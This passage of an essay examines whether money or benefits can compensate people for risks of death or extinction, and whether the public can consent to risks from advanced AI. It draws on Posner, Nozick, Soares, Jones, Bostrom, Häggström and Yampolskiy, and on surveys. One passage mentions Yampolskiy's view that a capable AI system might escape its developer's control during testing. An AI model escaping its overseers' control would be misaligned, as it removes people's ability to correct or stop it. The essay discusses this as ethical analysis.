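He does not conclude that a life has infinite value or that every deadly project is wrong. If no number of roses could compensate someone for a day of rain, that would show only that roses are a poor measure of fine weather, not that fine weather is infinitely valuable. Money can measure more than roses can, but it cannot measure death. Officials must therefore defend a deadly project without claiming that they can compensate everyone.

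Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives*, agrees that money is a misleading measure because it is worthless to dying people, apart from what they can leave to others. But she defends pricing deaths in advance when each person's risk is small, and rejects it only when the risk is large. The example supports her distinction, because each person would need $1 million for a 50 percent chance of death but $99 million for a 99 percent chance, which is less than twice the risk.

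People who will probably die have less use for money, which economists call the dead-anyway effect. In *Statistical vs. identified lives in benefit-cost analysis*, Hammitt and Treich (2007) show that this effect can produce a paradox like Broome's even when nobody faces certain death. They also find that cost-benefit analysis does not always favor identified victims. The result depends partly on whether analysts ask how much money people would accept to bear a risk or how much they would pay to avoid it. In the example, even a person facing certain death could pay no more than her $1 million to avoid it.

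Broome's later lecture *How to value a person's life* (2022) proposes measuring the badness of a death by the well-being the person loses. The badness of a risk is then the badness of the death multiplied by its probability. On this view, exposing 10,000 similar people to a one-in-10,000 risk of death each is as bad as exposing one of them to certain death, although spreading the risk may be fairer. Officials can use such a measure to decide whether a project's benefits justify the deaths it will cause. But paying an equivalent sum of money would not restore any of the well-being the dead person lost.

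Broome's cases weaken claims about compensation more than claims about consent. Like the surgical patient who accepts a small risk of infection, the 1,000 people might validly accept a small risk of death for $1,001 each. If they did, the project's defenders could say that the victim had agreed to the risk, but not that the payment had made up for her death.

### What survivors can recover

Courts and life insurers assign sums of money to deaths every day. Courts often start from what the dead person would have earned, and life insurers pay the amount named in the policy. These payments can fully replace the income a family has lost.

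The reply succeeds for the survivors' losses, but neither figure measures what the dead person lost. Karhu uses an example in *Non-Compensable Harms* to show how much the two losses can differ. If Jones wrongfully breaks Smith's finger, he must pay Smith's medical bills and compensate him for the pain and lost wages. If Jones kills Smith, he cannot compensate him, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Jones therefore appears to owe Smith less for killing him than for breaking his finger. He may owe Smith's family a great deal, but only if Smith had a family and Jones did not kill them too.

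Karhu grants that people may be able to benefit the dead a little, for instance by carrying out their wishes, but he doubts that this could make up for decades of happy life. He proposes that a wrongdoer who cannot compensate his victim owes the shortfall to the world, and must do good elsewhere in proportion to it. A rich killer might then discharge his duty by donating several thousand pounds, enough by some estimates to save a life in a very poor country. Karhu blames this on the way wealth is distributed. Even if he is right, the donation benefits a stranger and leaves the victim uncompensated.

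Courts sometimes award damages that make little sense as compensation. Goodin discusses awards for lost enjoyment of life to people whose brain damage is so severe that they are unaware of the loss. Lawyers defend these awards by arguing that injuring someone so badly should not cost the defendant less than injuring her less severely. This is a good reason to make the defendant pay, but it has nothing to do with restoring the victim.

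### From injury to extinction

Money can help fewer people as a disaster grows. If the woman in the town is injured but survives, the developer and its insurer can pay, and she can claim the money and spend it. It will restore her finances and perhaps, through medical treatment, some of her health.

If she dies and leaves a husband and children, the same companies can pay them. The money can replace her income, but not her companionship. If she lived alone and supported nobody, there may be no one who can claim a large financial loss, although she has lost as much as a woman with a family would have.

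Mass death also reduces the number of people who can pay. The fair contracts in the worked example assume a large group of insurers whose total wealth is the same whatever happens, a condition Cook and Graham state in a footnote. When one person in ten suffers a loss, the other nine can each give up about 23 to raise her wealth from 100 to 308. When everyone suffers it at once, average wealth is still 100, and no contract among them can raise it. Full compensation is then impossible unless outsiders or earlier savings supply the difference.

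When survivors must fund the compensation for a catastrophe, the amount each of them owes grows faster than the death toll. At $1 million per death, the average survivor owes $1 million if half of the population dies. If 90 percent die, the average survivor owes $9 million, at a time when most of the economy has stopped working. A government acting as the insurer of last resort could spread the cost over many years, but it would still have to raise the money from survivors unless other countries helped.

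There would also be fewer people to receive the money. Suppose each victim has five close relatives and deaths occur at random. If half the population dies, about 3 percent of victims leave no close relative alive. If 90 percent dies, the share is 59 percent. Both figures would be higher if deaths clustered in households. The survivors with claims would also have to fund them, so much of the money would only move from one bereaved family to another.

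Madock (2021), in *The Irreplaceability of Place*, applies Goodin's distinction to people who lose their homeland and argues that compensation fails them. Survivors of a catastrophe that destroyed their town would be in a similar position, because paying each family would not bring back the community they had shared.

Human extinction would leave nobody to pay compensation, claim it or be restored by it. An insurer could promise every customer a trillion dollars in the event of extinction without risking anything, because it would never have to pay. No court would remain to enforce a law that made a developer liable for extinction. Karhu's puzzle also doesn't extend to extinction, since nobody would be left to compensate the victims or to do good elsewhere instead.

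Broome adds that extinction may be bad for reasons beyond the well-being of individuals, because the human species may have a value of its own. Even an ideal payment to each person would not make up for that loss. People exposed to extinction could be paid only beforehand, for bearing the risk.

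## If people are paid in advance for a risk, have they accepted it?

Richard Posner, an American legal scholar who later became a federal judge, gave the best-known argument that being paid in advance for a risk amounts to consenting to it. Posner thought courts should choose the rules that make society richest, and he needed to justify those rules to people who lose under them without having agreed to them.

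### Posner's lottery ticket

Posner (1980), in *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm*, argues that someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has consented to the loss, provided there was no fraud or duress. The buyer paid for a chance of winning and received it. He applies the same idea to business. An entrepreneur ruined by a competitor's better product never agreed to be ruined, but the profits that attract people into business are high enough, on average, to compensate for the risk of failure. Economists call this ex ante compensation, meaning payment before anyone knows the outcome.

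Posner's more ambitious example concerns car accidents. Under strict liability, drivers pay for any harm they cause. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they were careless. Suppose the negligence rule is cheaper to run, so that a typical driver spends $900 a year on liability cover and accident insurance for herself, instead of the $1,000 she would spend under strict liability. If a careful driver then injures her, he owes her nothing. Posner argues that the $100 a year she saved in premiums has already compensated her. He thinks she would have chosen the cheaper rule if asked, and that courts can rely on this implied consent when asking everyone is impractical.

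If the argument works, a company could obtain the public's consent to a dangerous technology without asking anyone, by making sure that everyone gains enough from it in advance.

### Being better off is not agreeing

The philosopher Jules Coleman objected in the same issue of the journal, in *Efficiency, Utility, and Wealth Maximization* (1980), that compensation is different from consent. A payment can ensure that a person expects to be no worse off, but she must give consent herself, and she may refuse even when consenting would benefit her. The lottery buyer consented by buying a ticket. If someone had instead taken a dollar from her purse and left a ticket worth two dollars, her prospects would have been even better, but she would not have consented.

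Dworkin (1980) made a similar objection in *Why Efficiency?*. If an arrangement was in someone's interest, that is a reason to think she would have agreed to it, but Posner treats this as a kind of agreement. Dworkin had already attacked that step in *The Original Position* (1973), an essay on John Rawls. In his example, he owns a painting that he would have sold for $100 on Monday, when he did not know it was valuable. On Tuesday he learns its real value. Nobody could fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed to that price on Monday.

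The car example has another weakness, which is that only drivers get the lower premiums. A pedestrian who has never owned a car runs the risk of being hit but saves nothing on liability cover. Posner could reply that she gains in other ways, perhaps through cheaper deliveries, or that a rule can be justified without benefiting everyone. The second reply may well be right, but Posner would then have to give up the claim that each person who loses has been compensated.

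Critics have also pointed out that the argument would allow a government to force citizens to make risky loans to other citizens at a generous rate of interest. If the borrowers defaulted, officials could tell the lenders that they had lost nothing, because the chance of repayment with interest had been worth more than the money they had lent.

In Posner's most convincing cases, the person could have refused the risk. His later book, *The Problems of Jurisprudence*, compares a job that pays $50,000 for certain with one that has a 90 percent chance of paying $500,000. Someone who takes the second job and ends up with nothing has little to complain about, but she could have taken the first job instead.

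Suppose that before releasing its model, the developer in the water-plant case had mailed the woman in the town a check that fully compensated her for the added danger, and she had cashed it. Cashing the check would be evidence of consent only if returning it would have kept her out of danger. But the company would have released the model anyway, so if she had returned the check, she would have faced the same danger without the money.

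The payment still makes a moral difference. She can no longer complain that the company took the profits and left her only the risk, and if the sum was right, she has no reason to wish the arrangement had never happened. Posner's argument is therefore a better account of when an imposed risk is fair to someone than of when she has accepted it.

### Nozick on paying for the right to cross a boundary

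Robert Nozick, the most influential libertarian, found that he could not reject every risk that a person has not agreed to, though one might expect a libertarian to do so. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he describes each person's rights as a boundary and asks whether others may cross it without her permission if they compensate her fully.

He gives two main reasons why they may not always do so. One is that the person who crosses the boundary keeps everything the exchange produces, since full compensation leaves the victim only as well off as before. If a developer expects to make $500 billion from a model, and $80 billion would exactly compensate everyone it endangers, the company keeps $420 billion after paying them. In a negotiation, the exposed people might have held out for a share of that.

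The other reason is fear. People who know they would be paid for a broken arm still dread having it broken. If attackers only had to compensate the people they injured, everyone else would live in fear and receive nothing for it. Nozick thinks this justifies prohibiting some acts even when the attacker could pay. The case for prohibition is even clearer when no payment can compensate for the injury, as with death.

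Almost everything people do carries some risk of harming others, and a society that banned all of it would hardly be free. Nozick considers three rules for a risky act. A society could forbid the act and punish anyone who does it, whether or not harm follows. It could allow the act if the actor compensates those who are hurt. Or it could require the actor to pay everyone who bears the risk, including those who are never harmed. Only the third rule pays people in advance, and Nozick does not treat that payment as consent, because he is asking what a person may do to others who have not agreed.

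Nozick also thinks that people who prohibit a risky activity can owe compensation to those they stop. If a community forbids someone with epilepsy to drive, it makes itself safer by taking away something that nearly everyone else does and that they need for an ordinary life. So it owes them something for the disadvantage, perhaps the cost of taxis. Nozick uses this principle to defend the state. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he argues that people who enforce their own rights privately put others at enormous risk, so a dominant protection agency may stop them if it compensates them.

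Nozick's principle excludes both playing Russian roulette on an unwilling neighbor and using an unusual and dangerous manufacturing process. Stopping a company from training a frontier model looks more like banning that process than like taking away an epileptic's driver's license, although a ban on using AI at all might be closer to the license case.

Nozick did not claim to have a complete theory of risk, and his critics doubted that his approach could supply one. In *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a doctoral thesis on Nozick's book, Rabinowitz (1978) called Nozick's solution for risky acts "radically mistaken" and blamed his method of deriving a just state from a world without government. Any theory that starts from individual rights still has to permit some small risks, or nobody would be allowed to drive to work, but the rights themselves do not provide a threshold for which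 risks to permit.

### "Apocalypse insurance"

Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. In 2023, he applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies. He argued to people who favor free markets and distrust regulation that they have their own reasons to object to what the companies are doing.

Soares begins with ordinary liability. A factory that fills the neighborhood with lead dust should pay for the damage, and if the bill is high enough the owner will switch to another metal. Liability fails when someone can cause more damage than he can pay for, and insurance is the usual remedy. Soares calls it "theft with extra steps" when someone takes such risks with neither money nor insurance, because he keeps the gains if things go well and leaves others to bear the losses if they don't.

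People often told him that the remedy could not work for extinction, since the insurer would never have to pay. He answers that the premium in this case must go to the people at risk, individually and in advance. He compares this to a trade in which airlines would pay each person living under their flight paths a very small sum for the risk of a crash, which would also encourage the airlines to build safer planes. AI developers would owe everyone on Earth a similar but far larger payment.

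Some readers replied that a payment made before any loss is not insurance. They are right about the term, because the payment is a price for bearing a risk and transfers none of that risk to anyone else. But other objections would apply whatever the payment was called.

Estimates of the probability vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent among generalists with strong forecasting records and 3 percent among AI specialists. A payment proportional to the risk would be about eight times larger under the specialists' estimate. There is no record of past cases to estimate from, as there is for airline crashes. If officials could set the probability, they could shut down any activity they disliked by setting it high, which is what libertarians most want to prevent.

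A reasonable person might also refuse any sum if the risk is high enough, and people reach that point at different levels of risk. One reader would take a 16 percent chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse any amount if already worth $50 million. Since a company cannot endanger some people and spare the rest, one person who refuses any sum could block the whole trade.

Soares allows that companies might pay partly with shares of the wealth their technology will create. Another objection is that a company that planned to keep 10 percent of the universe's resources and give humanity 90 percent could offer 91 percent instead. On paper, the extra 1 percent would exceed any conceivable premium, but only a hypothetical split would have changed. Soares anticipated part of this problem. He doubts that the future is the companies' to give away, and he asks whether they should get credit for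 all the value AI might create or only for what a slightly later and safer developer would not have created anyway.

His general reply is that he was defending a principle, not a scheme. The principle is that risking other people's lives without being able to cover the loss wrongs them, even by the standards of someone who wants very little government. He agrees that the proposal is underspecified and doubts that the world could administer it. He instead advocates an international halt to advanced AI development, enforced by governments.

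Despite the objections, a company that cannot find a price still does not seem entitled to go ahead without paying. A buyer who cannot agree on a price with the owner of a house does not get the house. But a rule requiring everyone's agreement seems too strong as it stands, because one resident could stop an airline by refusing every offer. Soares also accepts that some small costs are not worth billing for.

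### Working out the price

Economists commonly price small risks of death by the extra pay workers require to take them. Suppose workers will take a job with an extra 4-in-100,000 chance of dying each year if it pays $400 more a year. Among 100,000 such workers, about four more would die each year and the extra pay would total $40 million, or $10 million per death. This figure is called the value of a statistical life. US agencies use figures of about this size when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

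If a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $10. Paying that to each of 8 billion people would cost $80 billion, which the largest technology companies could raise. A 1 percent risk would come to $100,000 each, or $800 trillion in total, which is more than six years of the world's economic output.

These totals apply the value of a life estimated in rich countries to everyone. If the value instead rises in proportion to income, the world average is nearer $1.6 million, and the bill for a 1 percent risk falls to around $130 trillion, which is still about a year of world output. Scaling the value to income would also mean paying a farmer in Malawi a small fraction of what an American receives for the same risk, which is hard to defend as fair even if both would accept their payments.

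A more basic problem is that the $10 million figure describes only how people respond to tiny risks. It does not imply that someone would accept a 10 percent chance of death for $1 million, let alone certain death for $10 million. The money is useful to her only if she lives, and each additional dollar is worth less to her than the one before.

A simple model shows how quickly the required payment can rise with the risk. Suppose a person has lifetime wealth of $1 million, and her utility is 11 − 1/w if she lives, where w is her wealth in millions of dollars, and 0 if she dies. Her utility is now 10, and more money raises it, but never to 11. For small risks, these numbers give a value of a statistical life of $10 million. The payment c, also in millions, that leaves her indifferent to a risk p of death satisfies (1 − p)(11 − 1/(1 + c)) = 10.

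| Chance of death | Price at $10 million per statistical life | Payment she would need in the model |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $10 | $10 |
| 1% | $100,000 | about $112,000 |
| 5% | $500,000 | about $1.1 million |
| 9% | $900,000 | $90 million |
| 10% | $1 million | no sum is enough |

Once her risk of death is just above 9 percent, no finite payment is enough, because even unlimited wealth would raise her utility by only a tenth, which cannot make up for a one-in-eleven chance of losing everything. The exact threshold depends on the formula. In the earlier example from Broome's work, where people cared only about money they would live to spend, the required payment stayed finite for any risk short of certain death. But whenever there is a limit to how much good money can do a person, there is some risk of death that no payment can make up for.

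People would want even more money to accept a risk of extinction. Workers who accept a dangerous job expect their families to outlive them, and the extra pay is attractive partly because they can leave it to someone. Extinction would kill their heirs too. A company also couldn't give 8 billion people $100,000 each without taking goods and services from somewhere, because the payment produces none, and prices would rise until the money bought much less than $100,000 buys now.

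One of Soares's readers calculated a much smaller bill by pricing only the economy, which, as the reader acknowledged, puts no value on human lives. The reader valued the world at twenty years of its output and multiplied that by the 0.38 percent forecast, which gives about $8 trillion, or about $100 billion a year over 77 years. At $10 million per statistical life, the same 0.38 percent comes to about $300 trillion.

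### Paying people with the benefits of AI

AI companies offer people a better future, with faster growth and cures for disease, rather than money for bearing risk. On Posner's reasoning, those benefits count as advance compensation for the risk if they are large enough.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculates how much risk AI's economic gains could justify. In his simplest model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction in each year that people use it. Society can stop at any time and keep its gains. Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth six times what a person consumes in that year. Using AI for another year is then worth the risk as long as that ratio stays below ten, the point at which 10 percent growth exactly offsets a 1 percent risk.

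How long society should run AI depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Society should then run AI for 40 years, by which time people consume 55 times as much as they did at the start, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. With somewhat more curvature (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), it should stop after about four and a half years, when consumption is up 57 percent and the accumulated risk is about 4 percent. Economists regard both coefficients as plausible, but choosing one over the other changes the acceptable risk about eightfold.

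The acceptable risk changes again if AI lengthens lives, because people would then be risking their remaining years to gain more of them. Suppose AI halves the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and people discount the future by 1 percent a year. The discounted value of a life rises from 50 years to about 67. A one-time extinction risk of 25 percent would exactly cancel that gain. Jones finds acceptable risks of about 25 to 30 percent in such cases, even with the more cautious utility functions.

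Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did much to make extinction from AI a subject of academic study, goes further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Considering only the interests of people alive today, he argues that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette, because without it everyone now living will die of something. If superintelligence lowered everyone's death rate to that of a healthy young adult, people could expect to live about 1,400 years. The average person now has about 40 years left, so developing it would raise life expectancy at any chance of catastrophe below 97 percent.

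Bostrom argues that developers should sometimes wait, because delay can make deployment safer. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, so if the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent now, a year's delay improves the average person's chance of survival if it brings the risk below about 19.4 percent. In models that account for safety progress, quality of life and the declining value of extra years, Bostrom often finds it best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

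The most obvious objection is that Bostrom leaves out everyone who might live later. He does so deliberately, knowing what difference it makes. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that if all possible future lives count equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. His newer result therefore depends on a contested view about whose interests count, and it gives people who care about their descendants no reason to accept the bet.

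The argument also depends on the 1,400 years. If an extra century means less to someone who has already lived ten, the acceptable risk falls. For example, if the value of a life grows only with the square root of its length, the threshold drops from 97 percent to 83 percent. That is still very high, so this reply alone doesn't defeat the argument. Doubting that the technology would deliver such long lives, or that its owners would share them, weakens the argument more, because a patient with a 5 percent chance of ever receiving the treatment has a much worse bet.

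The surgical comparison is weakest on consent. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement even for a promising operation, and these patients would disagree about when to operate. If a one-year delay would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 percent to 18 percent, a 20-year-old, who has perhaps one chance in a thousand of dying during the wait, should want it. An 80-year-old has about a 5 percent chance of dying during that year and, on Bostrom's assumptions, would do better to go ahead now. Calculating for an average person leaves out this conflict. It doesn't arise in Jones's model, because everyone there is alike and shares equally in the gains.

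Both works are about what would be in people's interests, and neither reports that anyone agreed to the risk. Someone who thinks the bet is excellent can use them to try to persuade the public. If the public still refuses, the calculations show at most that refusing is a mistake, and the public is allowed to make that mistake, just as competent patients are allowed to refuse surgery that would help them.

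### What happened when Swiss villagers were offered money

Posner's inference from payment to consent can also be tested. If people accept a risk because it leaves them better off, offering more money should lead more of them to accept it. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee ran this test in central Switzerland and published the results in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997).

In the spring of 1993, the Swiss authorities were considering Wolfenschiessen, a village in the canton of Nidwalden, as the site of a repository for low- and mid-level radioactive waste. A week before a referendum, interviewers questioned 305 residents from a large share of the village's households. They first asked whether people would vote to accept the repository, and 50.8 percent said yes, even though many considered the danger serious.

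The interviewers then repeated the question, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate every resident. They offered some people $2,175 a year, some $4,350 and some $6,525. These were substantial sums in a place where the median household earned a little over $4,500 a month. Acceptance fell to 24.6 percent. The size of the offer made no significant difference, and when interviewers raised it for those who had said no, only one person accepted. A smaller survey at possible sites for a second repository, in northeastern Switzerland, found that acceptance fell less, from 41 to 27 percent.

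People might have taken the offer of money as a sign that the repository was more dangerous than they had thought. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked respondents about this, and very few agreed. The researchers concluded that the offer had displaced a sense of civic duty. Many residents who were willing to take the waste because the country had to put it somewhere did not want to take it for money.

The study has limits as evidence about consent. The offers were hypothetical. The same people also answered twice within minutes, so some may have refused the second time in the hope of a better offer, although later increases persuaded almost nobody. The repository also met a national need that the residents shared. People might feel no duty to accept a risk from a private company building AI for profit, in which case offering them money would reduce their goodwill less.

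Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who treats payment as a substitute for asking people whether they consent. The second proposal added several thousand dollars a year to the first. By an economist's usual measure, that made it better for every resident, yet about a quarter of them withdrew the agreement they had just given without payment. An official who inferred their consent from the size of the payment would have been wrong about three residents in four.

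The people of Nidwalden also had the power to refuse. The canton's voters rejected the repository in 1995 and an exploratory tunnel for it in 2002, after which the project ended.

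## Can a whole public consent to a risk from AI?

The voters of Nidwalden could stop the waste repository because the authorities wanted to build it in their canton. An AI catastrophe could reach people anywhere, and no developer has to win a vote before releasing a model. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) illustrates the difference with a taxi ride. A passenger is riding with his two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift, and the driver asks whether to try jumping the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, and any sensible passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5, although the driver did ask the people he would be putting at risk.

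Häggström grants that GPT-5 might do far more good than the five minutes saved by the driver's jump, and that nobody has a reliable estimate of its chance of causing a catastrophe. But even with a better reason to jump, the driver would still have to ask the passengers for their consent if they were awake and there was time.

### Asking every exposed person

If every exposed person agreed to a risk, nobody could complain that it was imposed. Green calls it incredibly impractical to give a detailed consent form to everyone in the United States, and getting everyone to agree would be harder still. Even if a company could explain the danger to all 8 billion people and record their answers, 8,000 people would refuse if one in a million did. If each person had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that everyone would agree would still be only about one in 3,000.

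The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described a dilemma in 2006 that Häggström applies to AI. If each person's refusal can stop a project, almost no project that affects many people will go ahead. If one person's refusal cannot stop it, the arrangement "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", and Hansson thinks nobody should call it informed consent. The dilemma does not arise in medicine, because a patient who refuses an operation stops only her own. In *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, Asveld (2006) names scale as one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology.

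Hansson had other objections to applying informed consent outside medicine. One is that planners often cannot tell whose consent they need. This is a problem for disasters smaller than extinction, which would affect everyone. Before the attack on the water plant, nobody could have known which town to ask. He also objected that under informed consent people accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should help work out the alternatives. A public that could only say yes or no to a new model could not ask for a slower schedule or a more limited system.

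The veto would stop fewer projects if it applied only above some level of risk. Häggström points out that even crossing a street, which nobody needs the world's permission to do, has some tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. A veto limited to projects with a serious chance of killing everyone would not have blocked the printing press or electric power. It would still be a harsh rule for AI, because people disagree about whether the chance is serious, and anyone who thought it was could block the technology for everyone.

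Häggström considers geoengineering perhaps the closest comparison in the literature, and cites the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong's 2016 article on consent to it. Geoengineering means changing the climate on purpose, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. A farmer who objected could not keep the old climate over her own fields, just as someone who objects to advanced AI cannot live in a part of the world without it. The comparison is weaker in one way, because governments would probably decide on geoengineering as a public policy, whereas companies sell AI as a product, and it is easy to mistake millions of purchases for agreement.

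### Using AI as a sign of consent

ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch, and some people argue that the public consented to the AI companies' plans by using their products. The journalist Sigal Samuel (2024), in *Objection 1*, replies that most users know little about the downsides of these systems and that many feel they have to use them, just as she stays on X only because her profession treats it as important. She adds that even if using a chatbot counts as consent to that chatbot, it does not count as consent to building a machine that surpasses humans in general.

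Her point about pressure is the least persuasive of these. People may use AI because they fear falling behind at work, but they accept jobs and buy cars under similar pressure, and their agreement usually still counts as consent. The point about scope is much harder to answer, because a parent who asks a chatbot for a grocery list is not deciding whether to accept a risk of catastrophe.

Consent can be tacit. In an example from the philosopher A. John Simmons, the chair of a board proposes moving the next meeting and asks whether anyone objects, and the directors say nothing. Their silence is consent because they know the chair is asking for their agreement, have time to object, and can do so easily and with little harm to themselves. Someone who opens a chatbot does not know that anybody will treat this as agreement to a risk of catastrophe, and she has no way to register an objection and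 still use the product.

She also cannot escape the risk by closing her account. David Hume raised a similar difficulty in 1748 for the theory that people consent to their government by staying in the country. He said we might as well claim that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying on it, even though he would drown if he jumped off. The man could at least leave the ship, but a person who gives up AI loses its benefits and is still exposed to other people's use of it.

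Terms of service are more explicit, since the user has to accept them. But Green observes that these agreements protect the developer rather than the user, and he expects that if company lawyers wrote the consent forms for AI, they would place all the risk on users. Suppose a company added a clause in which each user acknowledged a 1 percent chance of human extinction. A court might not uphold it, because laws prevent companies from disclaiming liability for some injuries. Even if a court did, the clause would bind only the people who signed, so it could weaken their complaints but not that of the woman in the town, who did not sign.

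The terms may also go out of date. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) describes systems that change how they operate over time, so a user who accepts the terms today cannot know what her consent will cover next year.

### Consenting to something unpredictable

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can consent to the risks of an advanced AI system, because people can consent only to what they understand and nobody can explain or predict what such a system will do. In his view, developers are experimenting on human subjects, and the experiment would be unethical even if everyone agreed to take part.

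*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defends the premise about explanation, arguing that advanced systems could not accurately explain some of their decisions and that people would not understand some of the explanations the systems could give. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy illustrated the premise about prediction by comparing a program that books flights with a system that invents new physics. Engineers can test the booking program because they know what a mistake would look like, such as a flight that leaves after the date the traveler needs to arrive. They cannot list the possible mistakes of the physics system.

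People consent to marriage, emigration, parenthood and early drug trials without being able to foresee the results. *Autonomy Under Ignorance* (Fyfe and Lanphier, 2025) discusses Daniel Villiger's argument that a patient's consent can be valid even when a treatment will change her in ways she cannot anticipate. Yampolskiy's argument is too broad as it stands, because if ignorance of the outcome always ruled out consent, most of these decisions would be invalid.

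Consent does not always require an explanation either. Scientists do not fully understand how general anesthetics cause unconsciousness, yet patients consent to them every day. They can because doctors have used anesthetics in many millions of operations and know how often patients die. Yampolskiy's claim is about the specific actions of an AI system and does not rule out statistical forecasts. But nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, so the people exposed have neither an explanation nor a statistic. They could still agree to a danger of unknown size, as the volunteer in the early trial does.

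The volunteer, however, has protections that make her ignorance less dangerous. A committee has reviewed the trial, researchers must report injuries, and she can withdraw. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* generalizes the point, arguing that consent without full information can be valid if institutions protect the person's autonomy. Millar and Hepner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, propose similar protections for the public. They want developers who test robots and AI in public to alert people that they are in an experiment, keep existing safeguards in place, and report accidents well enough for outsiders to judge when the experiment should end.

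These measures suit a self-driving car on a city street. A pedestrian who reads a warning sign can take another route, and the city can suspend the test after a crash. Neither measure would help with a system that had escaped its developer's control, which Yampolskiy thinks a sufficiently capable system might do during testing. His argument would therefore be stronger if it relied more on people's inability to withdraw than on their inability to understand the risk. People can agree to something they cannot predict, but it is much harder to justify treating them as volunteers when they can neither leave the trial nor end it.

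### How much risk would people accept?

A company that is sure people would agree to a risk from AI if they understood what AI offers has little reason not to ask them. It might argue that it can presume their agreement, as doctors do with unconscious patients, but doctors rely on this reasoning because those patients cannot speak for themselves, which is not true of the public.

The Manhattan Project had a better excuse than AI developers have for not asking the public to consent to a catastrophic risk. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, three physicists examined whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström recounts that they found this very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable", and the test went ahead. The project's leaders could not have asked the public without revealing the bomb, whereas AI developers discuss the danger openly.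 Häggström notes that Altman has spoken of "lights out for all of us" as the worst case, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated the risk at 10 to 25 percent in 2023.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, while he was working on safety at OpenAI. In it, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe she would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2 percent. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept from continued AI development. He does not give his own figure, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

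Aaronson was describing his own preferences, and other people's will differ. If the median limit were 2 percent and a government adopted it for everyone, about half the population would face more risk than they were willing to accept. Views of the risk itself also change. In a later post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson admitted that he had not seen as far ahead as some who warned of disaster, and said the least he could do was update his views.

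Even if everyone agreed on a 2 percent limit, its effect would depend on what it applied to. Häggström warns against applying it to each new model separately, because the risks accumulate. If each release carries a chance p of extinction, given that humanity has survived the earlier ones, the chance of surviving n releases is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 2 percent per release, the chance of surviving 35 releases is 49 percent.

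| Chance of extinction per release | Survival after 10 releases | After 35 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 49% | 13% |
| 1% | 90% | 70% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

One objection is that the risks of successive models are related. If the only danger were that all such systems are uncontrollable, and this would be obvious at once, surviving the first release would be good evidence that the next was safe. That is a reason to expect p to fall over time, but it does not justify the limit, because a rule that permits a 2 percent risk each time still permits a whole series of them, even if developers are unlikely to take them all.

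A developer could also evade a limit per release by dividing one large step into several small ones. To keep the total risk at 2 percent over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.058 percent, or one in 1,700. The total would have to cover every developer, so someone would need the authority to divide it among competing companies in different countries. A person who accepts a 2 percent risk once, in exchange for all of humanity's great answers, has not agreed to take that risk again with each new version of a product.

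### What surveys can show

Polls are the most direct evidence of what people would say if asked. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed more than 2,000 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. According to a Time magazine report that Häggström cites, 87 percent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before releasing them, and 60 percent favored outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI.

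In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. More than 100,000 people signed its call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that the work would be safe and controllable, as well as "strong public buy-in". The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. Sixty-four percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until they had proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation.

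The signers chose to sign, so their number does not show what the public thinks. The surveys are better evidence, but campaigners paid for both. Asking whether companies should prove that something is safe also makes one answer sound much more responsible than the other. Few respondents would have considered the medicines or income they might lose under a prohibition. In Wolfenschiessen, adding one sentence about compensation halved the number of villagers who accepted the repository.

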